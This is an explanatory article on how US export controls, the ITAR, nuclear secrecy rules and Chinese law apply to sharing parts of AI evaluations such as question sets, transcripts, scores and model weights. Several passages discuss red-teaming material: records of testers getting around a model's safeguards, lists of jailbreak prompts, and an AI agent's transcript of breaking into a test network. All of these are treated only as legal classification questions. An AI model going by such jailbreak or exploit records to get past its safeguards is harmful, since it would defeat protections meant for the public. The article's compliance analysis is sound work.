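# How United States and Chinese export and secrecy rules apply to sharing AI evaluation knowledge

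## What AI evaluation knowledge is and why export law reaches it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and independent testers also evaluate models. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as arithmetic or translation. Some test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by developing weapons or carrying out a cyberattack. A result showing that it could is called a dangerous-capability finding.

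People who evaluate AI systems live in many countries and have good reasons to share what they know. A British tester may want to rerun an American test, or a laboratory in California may want to warn one in Beijing. Whether they may lawfully share this knowledge depends largely on export law, which covers knowledge as well as goods such as machine parts and microchips.

### The parts of an evaluation

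An evaluation produces several separable products, here called evaluation parts, and the law can treat each one differently. Two guides together name most of these parts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers the working materials: test items, procedures, code and logs. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union that includes the United States but not China. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological misuse, adds the threat model at the start of an evaluation and the interpretation of results at the end.

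A harmless example helps distinguish the parts of AI evaluation knowledge. Suppose a team at a Chicago university wants to know whether a language model can coach a complete beginner through baking sourdough bread.

| Evaluation part | What it contains | In the sourdough test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who might do what with the model's help | A beginner with a home oven bakes loaves good enough to sell |
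| Method | The procedure for prompting the model, choosing its settings and grading its replies | Every question goes to the model five times, with prompts that the team tuned on separate questions |
| Question set | The test items, with their answers or a grading scheme | 120 questions on flour, fermentation and ovens, with an answer key by three bakers |
| Test code | The software that puts the questions to the model and grades what comes back | A short program |
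| Transcripts | The full record of inputs and outputs, including those of any second model that acts as grader | 600 exchanges about bread |
| Scores | The numbers | 81% correct, against 64% for hobby bakers |
| Written finding | The conclusion and the reasoning behind it | The model can bring a beginner to a saleable loaf |

These parts differ greatly in how much they would teach a stranger. A score of 81% reveals nothing about how to bake bread, but a patient reader could learn to bake from the answer key and transcripts without using the model. Similarly, in an evaluation about a toxin, the score reveals very little, while the answer key and transcripts may contain working instructions.

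It is easy to underestimate how sensitive an evaluation's method can be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and, if the testers tried to get around them, which techniques they used and what effect those had. That record is harmless in a test about bread, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it can show readers how to get dangerous answers out of the model.

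### Information as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a recipe or a laboratory protocol can count as technology.

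People can export technology without sending a file. Under BIS's *Release*, a section of the EAR, a conversation with a foreign person can release technology, and so can letting that person inspect something that reveals it. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory in California, warns its staff that a demonstration, briefing or site visit may release technology. If this happens inside the United States, the rules treat it as an export to the foreign person's own country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

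BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the rules) makes everything in the United States, and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. BIS keeps a control list on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99. The sourdough answer key, if it counts as technology at all, is EAR99.

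The State Department runs a second, stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The ITAR cover the military items on the US Munitions List and information about them, called "technical data". The Treasury also administers sanctions, while the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control nuclear exports.

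A test of a chatbot can fall under export rules for pathogens and missiles because of its subject matter. The lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) worked through the biological case in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. The EAR control proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. If a model generates such information during a test, or an evaluator writes it down, passing it to a foreign team member may require permission from BIS. Their examples include a Canadian researcher who drafts the prompts, a British employee who receives the testing protocol, and a European academic who reads the report. In their view, the rules may apply even if the model learned only from public documents, because a model can combine public facts into something new that the rules control.

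This argument comes from advocates of reform, and no court or agency has endorsed it in those terms. But developers take the problem seriously. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

China has its own lists of technologies whose export it forbids or restricts, and its own laws on state secrets and data. BIS notes at the start of Part 734 that complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law, so an exchange between Chicago and Shanghai may have to comply with both countries' laws.

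### Why US law leaves open science alone

Most published science falls outside these controls, for reasons that go back to a Cold War dispute over what the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. Washington had been debating restraints on scientific communication since 1976, when a Defense Science Board study known as the Bucy report appeared, according to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985). In the early 1980s the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the question, published as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It is usually called the Corson report after its chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its introduction quotes Frank Carlucci, then deputy secretary of defense, who complained in January 1982 that the Soviets exploited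 scientific exchanges in "a highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort".

Corson's panel accepted that a substantial amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to military systems. It found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of this. Its one special worry about research projects was that visitors would gain know-how by taking part in them for a long time. The panel weighed the small loss through universities and open communication against the harm of restricting them, which included slower science and fewer trained engineers. It preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy.

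The panel therefore wanted no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met four tests together:

- It is developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
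- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research would meet all four criteria and still not justify classification (formal government secrecy). For this narrow "gray area", the panel would have allowed written agreements with the university. These could bar nationals of designated countries from a government-supported project, or give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, without the power to order them. The panel advised against applying the EAR or the ITAR to gray-area research.

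President Reagan issued a simpler policy three years later. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, is dated 21 September 1985. Under it, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government controls it through classification, which the funding agency has to consider before awarding the grant.

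That left no official category between open and classified, though officials had been using an unofficial one. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* mentions a "sensitive" stamp that was not in the classification rules but was used to keep foreign nationals away from some research. The directive also left a loophole, because it barred restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Physics Today reported a covering memorandum in which the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, pointed out that agencies kept whatever powers over unclassified information Congress had given them. Export control statutes grant such powers.

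The directive is still in force, and the EAR's own exclusion for fundamental research follows the same idea, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). But the rival is now China, whereas in 1982 Corson's panel noted that American policy was to help China advance its industrial technology. Mayer Brown describes pressure in the opposite direction, including a September 2025 bill that would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with Chinese institutions that do defence work.

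More fundamentally, the directive does not cover much of the most sensitive AI testing, which companies do in-house at their own expense. It concerns federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and its definition excludes proprietary work. A company that wants the favorable treatment given to open research must find a basis for it in the export regulations themselves.

### The order of questions

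In Part 732 of the EAR, BIS tells exporters to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they are involved in. For evaluation knowledge it makes sense to fold some of these together and to add two questions, one about exclusions and one about foreign law. A person who wants to share an evaluation part can then ask, in this order:

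1. What is the part? The answer depends on what it contains, and the word "evaluation" on the cover settles nothing. Information that falls outside the EAR's definition of technology is, with a minor exception, not subject to the EAR.
2. Does an exclusion remove it from control? If the Chicago team has put its question set on a public website, the EAR inquiry normally stops here.
3. Who receives it? This means the person's country and also the employer, since some organisations face restrictions that their compatriots do not.
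4. What will they do with it? Some uses, weapons work above all, can create a licence requirement for an item that would otherwise need none.
5. What does the other country's law say? A favourable answer to the second question does not dispose of this one. It matters most when the colleague abroad is supposed to send something back.

The questions apply to each part separately. The team might publish its scores and send its code to anyone who asks, but still have to consider carefully whether to share the transcripts.

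### The trouble with findings kept from the public

US export controls exclude information that is shared openly, so a finding that a laboratory withholds from the public and shows to a few foreign colleagues loses that protection. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, section 734.8 of the EAR, technology in research results becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that confidential AI test results generally will not qualify for the exclusions.

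McCaslin and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports and give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, which can then vouch for the work. If the developer is in San Francisco and the institute is in London, the handover is an export of information that the developer has decided not to publish. A similar problem arises even with harmless tests, because evaluators often keep questions or answers private so that future models cannot train on them.

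A part that loses the protection may still be shareable without a licence, depending on the first question, what it contains. The Chicago team can keep its answer key unpublished and still email it to a colleague in Toronto without a licence, barring an unusual recipient or use, because the key is at most EAR99. A team whose unpublished answer key describes how to produce a controlled toxin may well need a licence before showing it to even one colleague in Shanghai. Publishing that key might take it out of the EAR, but it would also make the instructions available to everyone.

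## Finding which parts of an evaluation are on a US control list

The US control lists have no entry for AI evaluations. To classify part of an evaluation, a team has to work out what a reader could learn to make or do from it, then check whether a list covers that.

It makes sense for the team to start with the stricter rules, which are the US Munitions List and the Energy Department's nuclear rules, and to turn to the Commerce Department's control list only if neither applies. Under BIS's *Part 774*, which contains the Commerce list, the EAR do not govern an item that the Munitions List describes, because the State Department has jurisdiction over it. Most commercial goods are on neither list and so are EAR99, according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control* guide, and the EAR restrict them only for embargoed countries and for prohibited users and uses. Exporters normally classify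 their own items, though they can ask BIS for an official answer.

The first digit of an ECCN gives its category. Category 1 includes chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and category 4 is computers. The letter gives the type of item, with C for materials, D for software and E for technology. So 1E351 is technology relating to chemicals or organisms, and 4D004 is software relating to computers. If parts of an evaluation are listed at all, written parts usually belong under E and test code under D.

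### When information counts as controlled technology

BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, counts information as technology only if it is "necessary" for the development, production, use, maintenance or repair of an item. Three of these terms have their own meanings:

- Development is everything before serial production, including design research, the testing of prototypes and pilot production.
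- Production is every stage of making the item, including inspection and quality assurance.
- Use is operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long read this as all six together, unless an entry names some of them separately.

Much harmless information meets this definition. The control list is narrower because it covers technology only if it is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, a condition that the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces from the regulations. BIS defines as "required" only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

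BIS illustrates this with a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production techniques let a factory make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding two more lets it make one that reaches the 400 MHz threshold. Only the last two techniques are "required", even though the factory uses all five to make the listed product.

Entries for pathogens have no performance figure like 400 MHz, and in such cases BIS relies on the ordinary description of the item. It gives the example of a military aircraft, where any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as required technology, however insignificant. By the same reasoning, a step peculiar to making a listed toxin is required technology, but general skill at growing cells is not.

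This is why a general test method usually ends up in EAR99. The control list has no entry for language models, so the method isn't tied to a listed item, even though testing a model before release could well count as part of developing it. The definitions of development and production both mention testing. The subject of the questions doesn't change the method's sensitivity. For example, a method for asking a model each question five times and averaging the grades is no more sensitive when the questions are about toxins.

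The answer key is different because it can be technology for a second item, the subject of the questions. Suppose the Chicago team follows its sourdough test with 50 questions about a listed toxin. Forty concern ordinary laboratory practice, and the answers to the other ten describe steps specific to making the toxin. Only those ten are likely to be controlled, so the team could separate them and treat the other forty as EAR99. Identifying the ten takes a toxin specialist as well as a lawyer, and a cautious team would also check whether the forty answers, read together, reveal the missing steps.

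A grading scheme needs the same care. If it awards a point for naming a particular step, it discloses that step, even if the team has removed the model answers.

### Biology and chemistry

The most important entry here is 1E001, which covers technology for developing or producing listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals, among other materials. Entry 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. OHSU's *Controlled Items*, a guide for staff at Oregon Health & Science University, assigns the technology for listed pathogens and toxins to 1E351 alone, so anyone who relied on it would look under the wrong entry for production know-how. A BIS notice in the Federal Register (2023) lists both entries among those the United States coordinates with the Australia Group, 43 countries with common controls against chemical and biological weapons.

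A separate entry, 1E350, covers technology for chemical production facilities. The technology entries refer to the list of chemicals, so they expand whenever that list does. When BIS added 24 precursor chemicals (ingredients for chemical weapons), it noted that technology for them also came under control. A question set can therefore move out of EAR99 even if its text hasn't changed, so a team that reuses an old set should check the current list.

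Category XIV of the US Munitions List covers agents with a military character, including biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. The ITAR control the technical data about them. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help turn a pathogen into a weapon might count as an export under the ITAR. The boundary between 1E001 and Category XIV roughly follows the stages of an attack. An answer about growing a listed pathogen probably falls under 1E001, while an answer about adapting it for use as a weapon probably falls under Category XIV, which has much stricter rules on foreign colleagues.

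How an evaluation tests for biological risk also affects its classification. Bloomfield and colleagues describe several approaches that Anthropic has reported:

- Short-answer questions test what a model knows about biological weapons. The classification depends on how specific the answers are. A question about which stage of a process is hardest is probably harmless, but a full account of how to get past that stage may not be.
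- Multistep tasks ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols. Successful transcripts are the likeliest of all to contain 1E001 technology.
- Proxy tasks ask a model to engineer a harmless organism, which stands in for a dangerous one. Information peculiar to an unlisted organism is EAR99, although a technique in the transcript might also be peculiar to a listed one.

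The proxy approach is sensible for a team that expects to work with foreign colleagues, though it makes the evaluation somewhat less realistic. Public tests such as WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, need no ECCN because they are available to anyone.

Transcripts are harder to classify than answer keys because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. The model may refuse, give a textbook summary or produce a wrong protocol. A wrong protocol is arguably not "necessary" for producing anything, but the evaluators may need an expert to confirm that it is wrong. A mostly correct protocol with one error could still contain controlled steps. It is also unsettled whether model-written text is technology subject to the EAR. For now, a careful team would classify a transcript as if a person had written it.

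### Nuclear information

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate and harsher law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which kept a category called Restricted Data from the 1946 Act it replaced. Restricted Data includes data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. It is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call this being "born secret".

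The government has applied this theory to people who never had access to official secrets. In 1979 it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer without a security clearance. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the theory was valid. The theory matters for AI because a language model could also draw sensitive conclusions from public facts.

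An answer key about weapon design could thus be a government secret, in which case the team could not lawfully show it even to American colleagues who lack clearance. Scores also need more care than in other fields, because marking a model's answer as correct confirms it, and confirmation by someone who knows the classified facts can itself disclose them.

AI laboratories are badly placed to write such tests because most of their staff have no clearance and cannot know exactly which details are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, is their natural partner. Anthropic has described letting the NNSA test a version of its model Claude in a top-secret environment. In August 2025 the company announced that it had also worked with the NNSA to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear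 conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic built it from a list of risk indicators that the NNSA could share with the company's technical staff. Under this arrangement, officials keep the secret knowledge and the laboratory gets something it can use, though it may not be able to pass this to a foreign partner.

Unclassified nuclear technology has its own Energy Department rules, known as Part 810. They cover technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities such as running reactors, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, so advice can be covered as well as documents. The department gives general permission for many transfers to listed countries, but China is not one of them, so transfers there need specific approval. Publicly available information is exempt.

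A nuclear question set could fall under three different regimes. Undergraduate physics is public knowledge, a detailed answer about operating an enrichment plant may fall under Part 810, and an answer about weapon design may be Restricted Data. The EAR also list some nuclear-related equipment, so even a question set with no secrets may need to be checked against the Commerce list.

### Intrusion software and how to build it

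The cyber entries depend on the term "intrusion software", which BIS defines as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

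Many exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw) meet this definition. Strangely, no entry on the Commerce list covers them. The list covers the tools and know-how around them instead:

- 4D004 is software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. A companion entry, 4A005, covers equipment that does the same.
- 4E001.a includes technology for developing, producing or using those tools.
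- 4E001.c is technology for developing intrusion software itself.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that an unpublished, working exploit is generally EAR99, while unpublished information about how to develop one may fall under 4E001.c. An offensive military exploit may instead belong on the Munitions List.

This odd division remained after a long dispute with security researchers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common export lists, added controls on intrusion software. BIS proposed adopting them in the Federal Register (2015), and it interpreted the development entry to include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Researchers would have needed licences for ordinary work, such as discussing unpatched flaws with colleagues and software companies abroad.

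BIS received almost 300 comments. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters objected that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate transactions, and that the control on development technology could cripple security research. BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, but these only drew more objections, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry in a letter that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls.

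American negotiators then went back to the Wassenaar group and secured changes in December 2017. The tool entries now referred to "command and control", which described software for malicious use more closely, and an exemption covered ordinary software updates. Researchers cared most about a note to 4E001, which removes technology from the entry when people share it as part of vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022.

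#### The carve-out for fixing flaws

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means giving such people the information they need to deal with an incident. BIS's examples of these people include software developers, network administrators, emergency response teams and organisers of bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). Technology that would otherwise be 4E001.c becomes EAR99 when it is shared for either purpose.

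The carve-out applies only if both the recipient and the purpose qualify. BIS says that a recipient with no responsibility for a fix does not qualify, which excludes much ordinary sharing among researchers. Commenters asked for wider definitions, and one suggested that BIS treat the routine sharing of exploits for cybersecurity as covered by the carve-out. BIS refused in the Federal Register (2022), arguing that much of what worried the commenters, such as describing attackers' tactics or identifying products with flaws, was never controlled.

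BIS has a point about those examples, but they are the easy cases. Researchers also learn from the details of how someone developed an exploit, and 4E001.c covers those details.

#### What License Exception ACE allows

The cyber entries require a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The main exception is License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which BIS created alongside the controls. The table is based on the current text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

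| Recipient of a listed intrusion tool or its technology | Does ACE allow it? |
|---|---|
| A private company in France | Yes |
| A British government institute | Yes |
| A private company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the company is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or medical institution |
| A Chinese citizen working for a private company in the United States | Yes, unless that person acts for a government that ACE excludes |
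| A Chinese government body | No |
| Anyone in Iran, North Korea or Cuba | No |

ACE is never available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

"Government" here includes government-operated research institutions, people who act on a government's behalf and bodies that provide public higher education, so a professor at a Chinese state university is probably a government end user. One company complained that it would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the rule.

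ACE does not cover exports to Chinese government bodies, even for vulnerability disclosure. But the note to 4E001 removes technology for vulnerability disclosure from the entry, so ACE's limits do not apply to it, as BIS explained in 2021. An American researcher could tell a Chinese government team responsible for fixing a flaw how it works and how to exploit it, but would need a licence to send that team a 4D004 tool.

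### Whether an AI agent's exploit transcript fits

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent a test network and tells it to break in. The agent studies the network, finds a flaw, makes several failed attempts and then gets in. The transcript records its commands, code and reasoning. BIS has not explained how the cyber entries apply to such a record, so the evaluator has to check each part of it separately.

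Some of the transcript is clearly outside the entries. BIS does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability, so the agent's account of finding the flaw should be EAR99. The finished exploit should also be EAR99, whether or not it meets the definition of intrusion software. If the agent only guessed a weak password, the transcript probably contains no intrusion software, since the agent did not have to build anything to escape detection or defeat a countermeasure.

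The account of how the exploit was built is harder to classify. An agent may record why its first version crashed, what it changed and how it got around the target's memory protection. That record looks very much like technology for developing intrusion software, which is controlled under 4E001.c. It should not matter that a machine wrote it, because the definition depends on what the information is for and includes no condition about its author. The result is rather perverse, since the evaluator can treat the working exploit as EAR99 but may need permission to share the agent's notes on making it.

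There is also a reasonable argument that much of what an agent writes is not controlled, because it is general debugging that any programmer would recognise, and general debugging is not peculiarly responsible for an exploit's ability to evade defences. This argument works well for a simple target with an old, public flaw, but it is much weaker when the agent has found a new way past a modern defence, which is the result evaluators most want to discuss.

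If the agent wrote a program to control its exploits on the machines it had entered, that program may be 4D004. The evaluator's own test code is general-purpose if it only gives a model a task and records its replies, but a system specially built and tuned to make models generate exploits could arguably be software for the "generation" of intrusion software. Nobody wrote 4D004 with language models in mind, so a laboratory with such a system would do well to ask BIS. Penetration-testing tools that encrypt their traffic often belong under a separate encryption entry, 5D002, which has its own exception.

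Whether the carve-out applies then depends on who receives the transcript and why. The evaluator can send the full transcript to the company whose software has the flaw, even a foreign one, so that the company can fix it. The carve-out does not cover sending it to an institute that wants to compare the abilities of two models, because the institute is not fixing the flaw. ACE covers that transfer if the institute is British, but neither ACE nor the carve-out covers a transfer to a private laboratory in Shanghai for the same purpose. The evaluator could still send the laboratory the score, the name of the affected product and a general description of the agent's tactics.

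A list of plain-English prompts that get round a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks or attacks, is probably EAR99 unless it includes the model's replies. Such prompts are not software, and a model's refusal of dangerous requests is not obviously a "protective countermeasure", which BIS explains as a technique for the safe execution of code.

### ECCN 4E091 and model weights

For a time, the control list had an entry for AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The rule created ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

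*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the rule in the AI law archive AGORA, shows that the control would have applied to weights from foreign data centres that used listed American chips, including the weights of models fine-tuned or compressed after training. A licence exception would have let organisations from listed allied countries receive weights if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards. A British institute that wanted to run tests on its own computers would have had to meet those standards.

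None of this happened, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it. That interim rule is mainly about Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and it refers to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI, as Executive Order 14434 requires. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes 4E091. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

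No entry on the Commerce list now names model weights, however much computing power went into training them. A frontier model's weights are therefore classed as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to US export rules but not named on the list. This seems a remarkable gap, given how much the same government does to keep advanced chips out of China. BIS can still require a licence because of who will receive the weights or how they will be used, or by writing to a particular company.

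The removal of 4E091 makes less difference to the other parts of an evaluation, because that entry covered model weights but not tests of them. Scores, prompting methods and general findings about what a model can do had no entry of their own before the AI Diffusion Rule and have none now.

### Likely classifications

The classifications below assume that the part is unpublished and that no exclusion applies.

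| Evaluation part | Likely classification | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | EAR99, if it is technology at all | It explains how to make a listed agent (1E001) or adapt one for military use (ITAR Category XIV) |
| Method | EAR99 | It includes worked examples with controlled content, or teaches exploit development (4E001.c) |
| Question set with answers | EAR99 for general knowledge; 1E001 for steps peculiar to producing a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical | BIS adds the subject to the list; the answers concern nuclear technology (Part 810) or weapon design (Restricted Data) |
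| Test code | EAR99 | It is specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software (4D004), or has listed encryption functions (5D002) |
| Transcripts | The same as a human-written document with the same content | The model refused or gave only general information; an agent recorded how it built an exploit (4E001.c) |
| Scores | EAR99 at most | They confirm particular answers about nuclear weapons (Restricted Data) |
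| Written finding | EAR99 if it only says what the model can do | It quotes controlled passages from the transcripts or answer key |
| Model weights, if shared for testing | EAR99 since the removal of 4E091 | BIS creates a new entry |

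## When published information and fundamental research are free of US control

An ECCN matters only for information that is subject to the EAR. A great deal of evaluation knowledge is not, because section 734.7 excludes published information and section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research. If either exclusion applies to part of an evaluation, the team can send that part to Toronto or Shanghai without determining its ECCN.

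BIS also has smaller exclusions for teaching in a university's catalogue courses, published patent applications and work on technical standards. The standards exclusion could help evaluators who draft testing standards with foreign colleagues. None of these exclusions affects sanctions, contracts or the arms regulations, which a team has to check separately.

### What counts as published

Under section 734.7 (eCFR, *Published*), unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Examples include open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences open to interested members of the public, and websites anyone can visit. Peer review makes no difference, so a blog post counts as much as a journal article.

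Many AI question sets fail the condition that recipients be free to pass the information on, because their owners approve each applicant by hand and make users promise not to repost the questions, to keep them out of training data. A set offered on those terms is not published, even if hundreds of people have a copy. A request not to repost probably doesn't stop a set from counting as published, since nobody has to obey it, but BIS has not addressed the point. A finding that ten AI companies and five governments share only among themselves is also unpublished.

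Two kinds of published material remain subject to the EAR. One is encryption software in entry 5D002, unless it meets further conditions, which can matter for test code. The other is a computer file that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. A team that got a model to write such a file and posted it online would still have export-control obligations.

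### Drafts that go abroad before publication

Researchers need to show their work to other people before it is public, and section 734.7 allows for this. It treats a submission as already published if the sender intends the information to become public on acceptance. The submission can be a manuscript or a presentation, but also a dataset or an algorithm. It can go to any of these people, American or foreign:

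- co-authors, and the editors and reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers and trade publications
- researchers who are conducting fundamental research
- organisers of open conferences and other open gatherings.

So the Chicago team could send its draft paper on sourdough, with the question set and test code, to a co-author in Shanghai and then to a machine-learning conference in Singapore. The rule does not name conference reviewers, but it presumably covers them because they work for the organisers. The rule does not cover the organisers of invitation-only workshops, where people tend to discuss the most worrying results.

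According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it.

The team has to intend to publish the specific material it sends. If it sends the Shanghai co-author the draft along with a folder of transcripts it means to keep private, the draft is excluded from the EAR but the folder is not. This difference is easy to miss because both arrive in the same email and concern the same project.

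In the official *Questions and Answers* from an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a scientist asks whether sending a paper on a listed subject to a foreign journal requires a licence. It does not, because the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. The answer would be different if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

### What "intended to be published" means

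BIS defines fundamental research much as the 1985 directive does, and requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is outside the EAR if it is "intended to be published".

Results count as "intended for publication" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction, even if they have not chosen a journal or a date. Suppose the Chicago team has not posted its 600 transcripts of a model talking about bread. The transcripts are still protected because the team is free to post them, but they would lose that protection if the team decided to keep them private.

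The form of a work does not affect whether it is controlled. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a student needed a licence or a licence exception to send a doctoral thesis abroad unless the research qualified as fundamental.

The exclusion can apply even to research with organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified items. Several Chinese research institutions are on it. BIS has confirmed that a collaboration limited to fundamental research is not subject to the list's licence requirements, because the resulting information is not subject to the EAR. A joint project that goes beyond fundamental research may need a licence.

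### Why controlled inputs stay controlled

The exclusion covers what comes out of a study, but not controlled technology that someone releases to the researchers to conduct the study. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, a guide from the Stanford-run national laboratory, applies the same limit to material under the arms regulations.

If a company lends the Chicago team an unpublished answer key about a listed toxin, and the team uses it to grade five models for an open paper, the team can share the scores with anyone because they are results. The key is an input, and some of it is probably 1E001 technology. Showing it to a Chinese doctoral student in the same office may therefore require a licence, as a deemed export, since both people are in Chicago. If the transcripts repeat passages from the key, the team would be unwise to treat those passages as its own results.

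An input to fundamental research is free of control if its owner intends to publish it. The people who can receive a submission before publication include researchers conducting fundamental research, so a company could send them its answer key early, but only if it planned to release the key.

### The ITAR's narrower rule

The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* confirms that the ITAR do not cover information in the "public domain." But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* defines that term more narrowly than the EAR define published information. Its list of ways information can become public still includes newsstands and second-class mail but does not mention the internet. Information released in any other form is in the public domain only if the responsible government agency has first approved the release.

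| Situation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| A team posts information on a public website | Published | Public domain only with prior agency approval, unless it is already public in another listed way |
| A researcher presents it at an open conference abroad | Published | The conference provision covers only events in the United States |
| A team sends a draft to a foreign co-author | Treated as published, if the team intends to publish it | No equivalent provision |
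| A US university conducts fundamental research | Protected | Protected, if the university is accredited |
| A company or non-profit conducts fundamental research | Protected, if it meets the same conditions | Not protected |

US universities may have less protection than they appear to. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, warns that unpublished results may not be in the public domain under the ITAR until the responsible agency approves their release.

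The bottom row of the table matters most for AI, because companies and non-profits do so much of the testing. Under the EAR they can claim the fundamental research exclusion. BIS refers to a "researcher, institution or company" that may decide to restrict its results, which would make little sense if companies could never qualify. The difficulty for a company is showing that it ordinarily publishes results of that kind and has not restricted these for commercial reasons.

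A company that publishes its results doesn't need to show any of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, which was releasing its first open-weight model, has sections on biological and chemical weapons. Under the EAR, readers in any country may have whatever Reflection published in those sections.

Under the ITAR, companies, non-profits and British universities cannot claim that their work is fundamental research, however open it is. They can use information that is already in libraries or patents, but they would need the agency's approval before releasing anything new about adapting a pathogen for use as a weapon. In practice, most evaluators are better off keeping such material out of their tests or writing those tests with a government partner.

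### How research loses its protection

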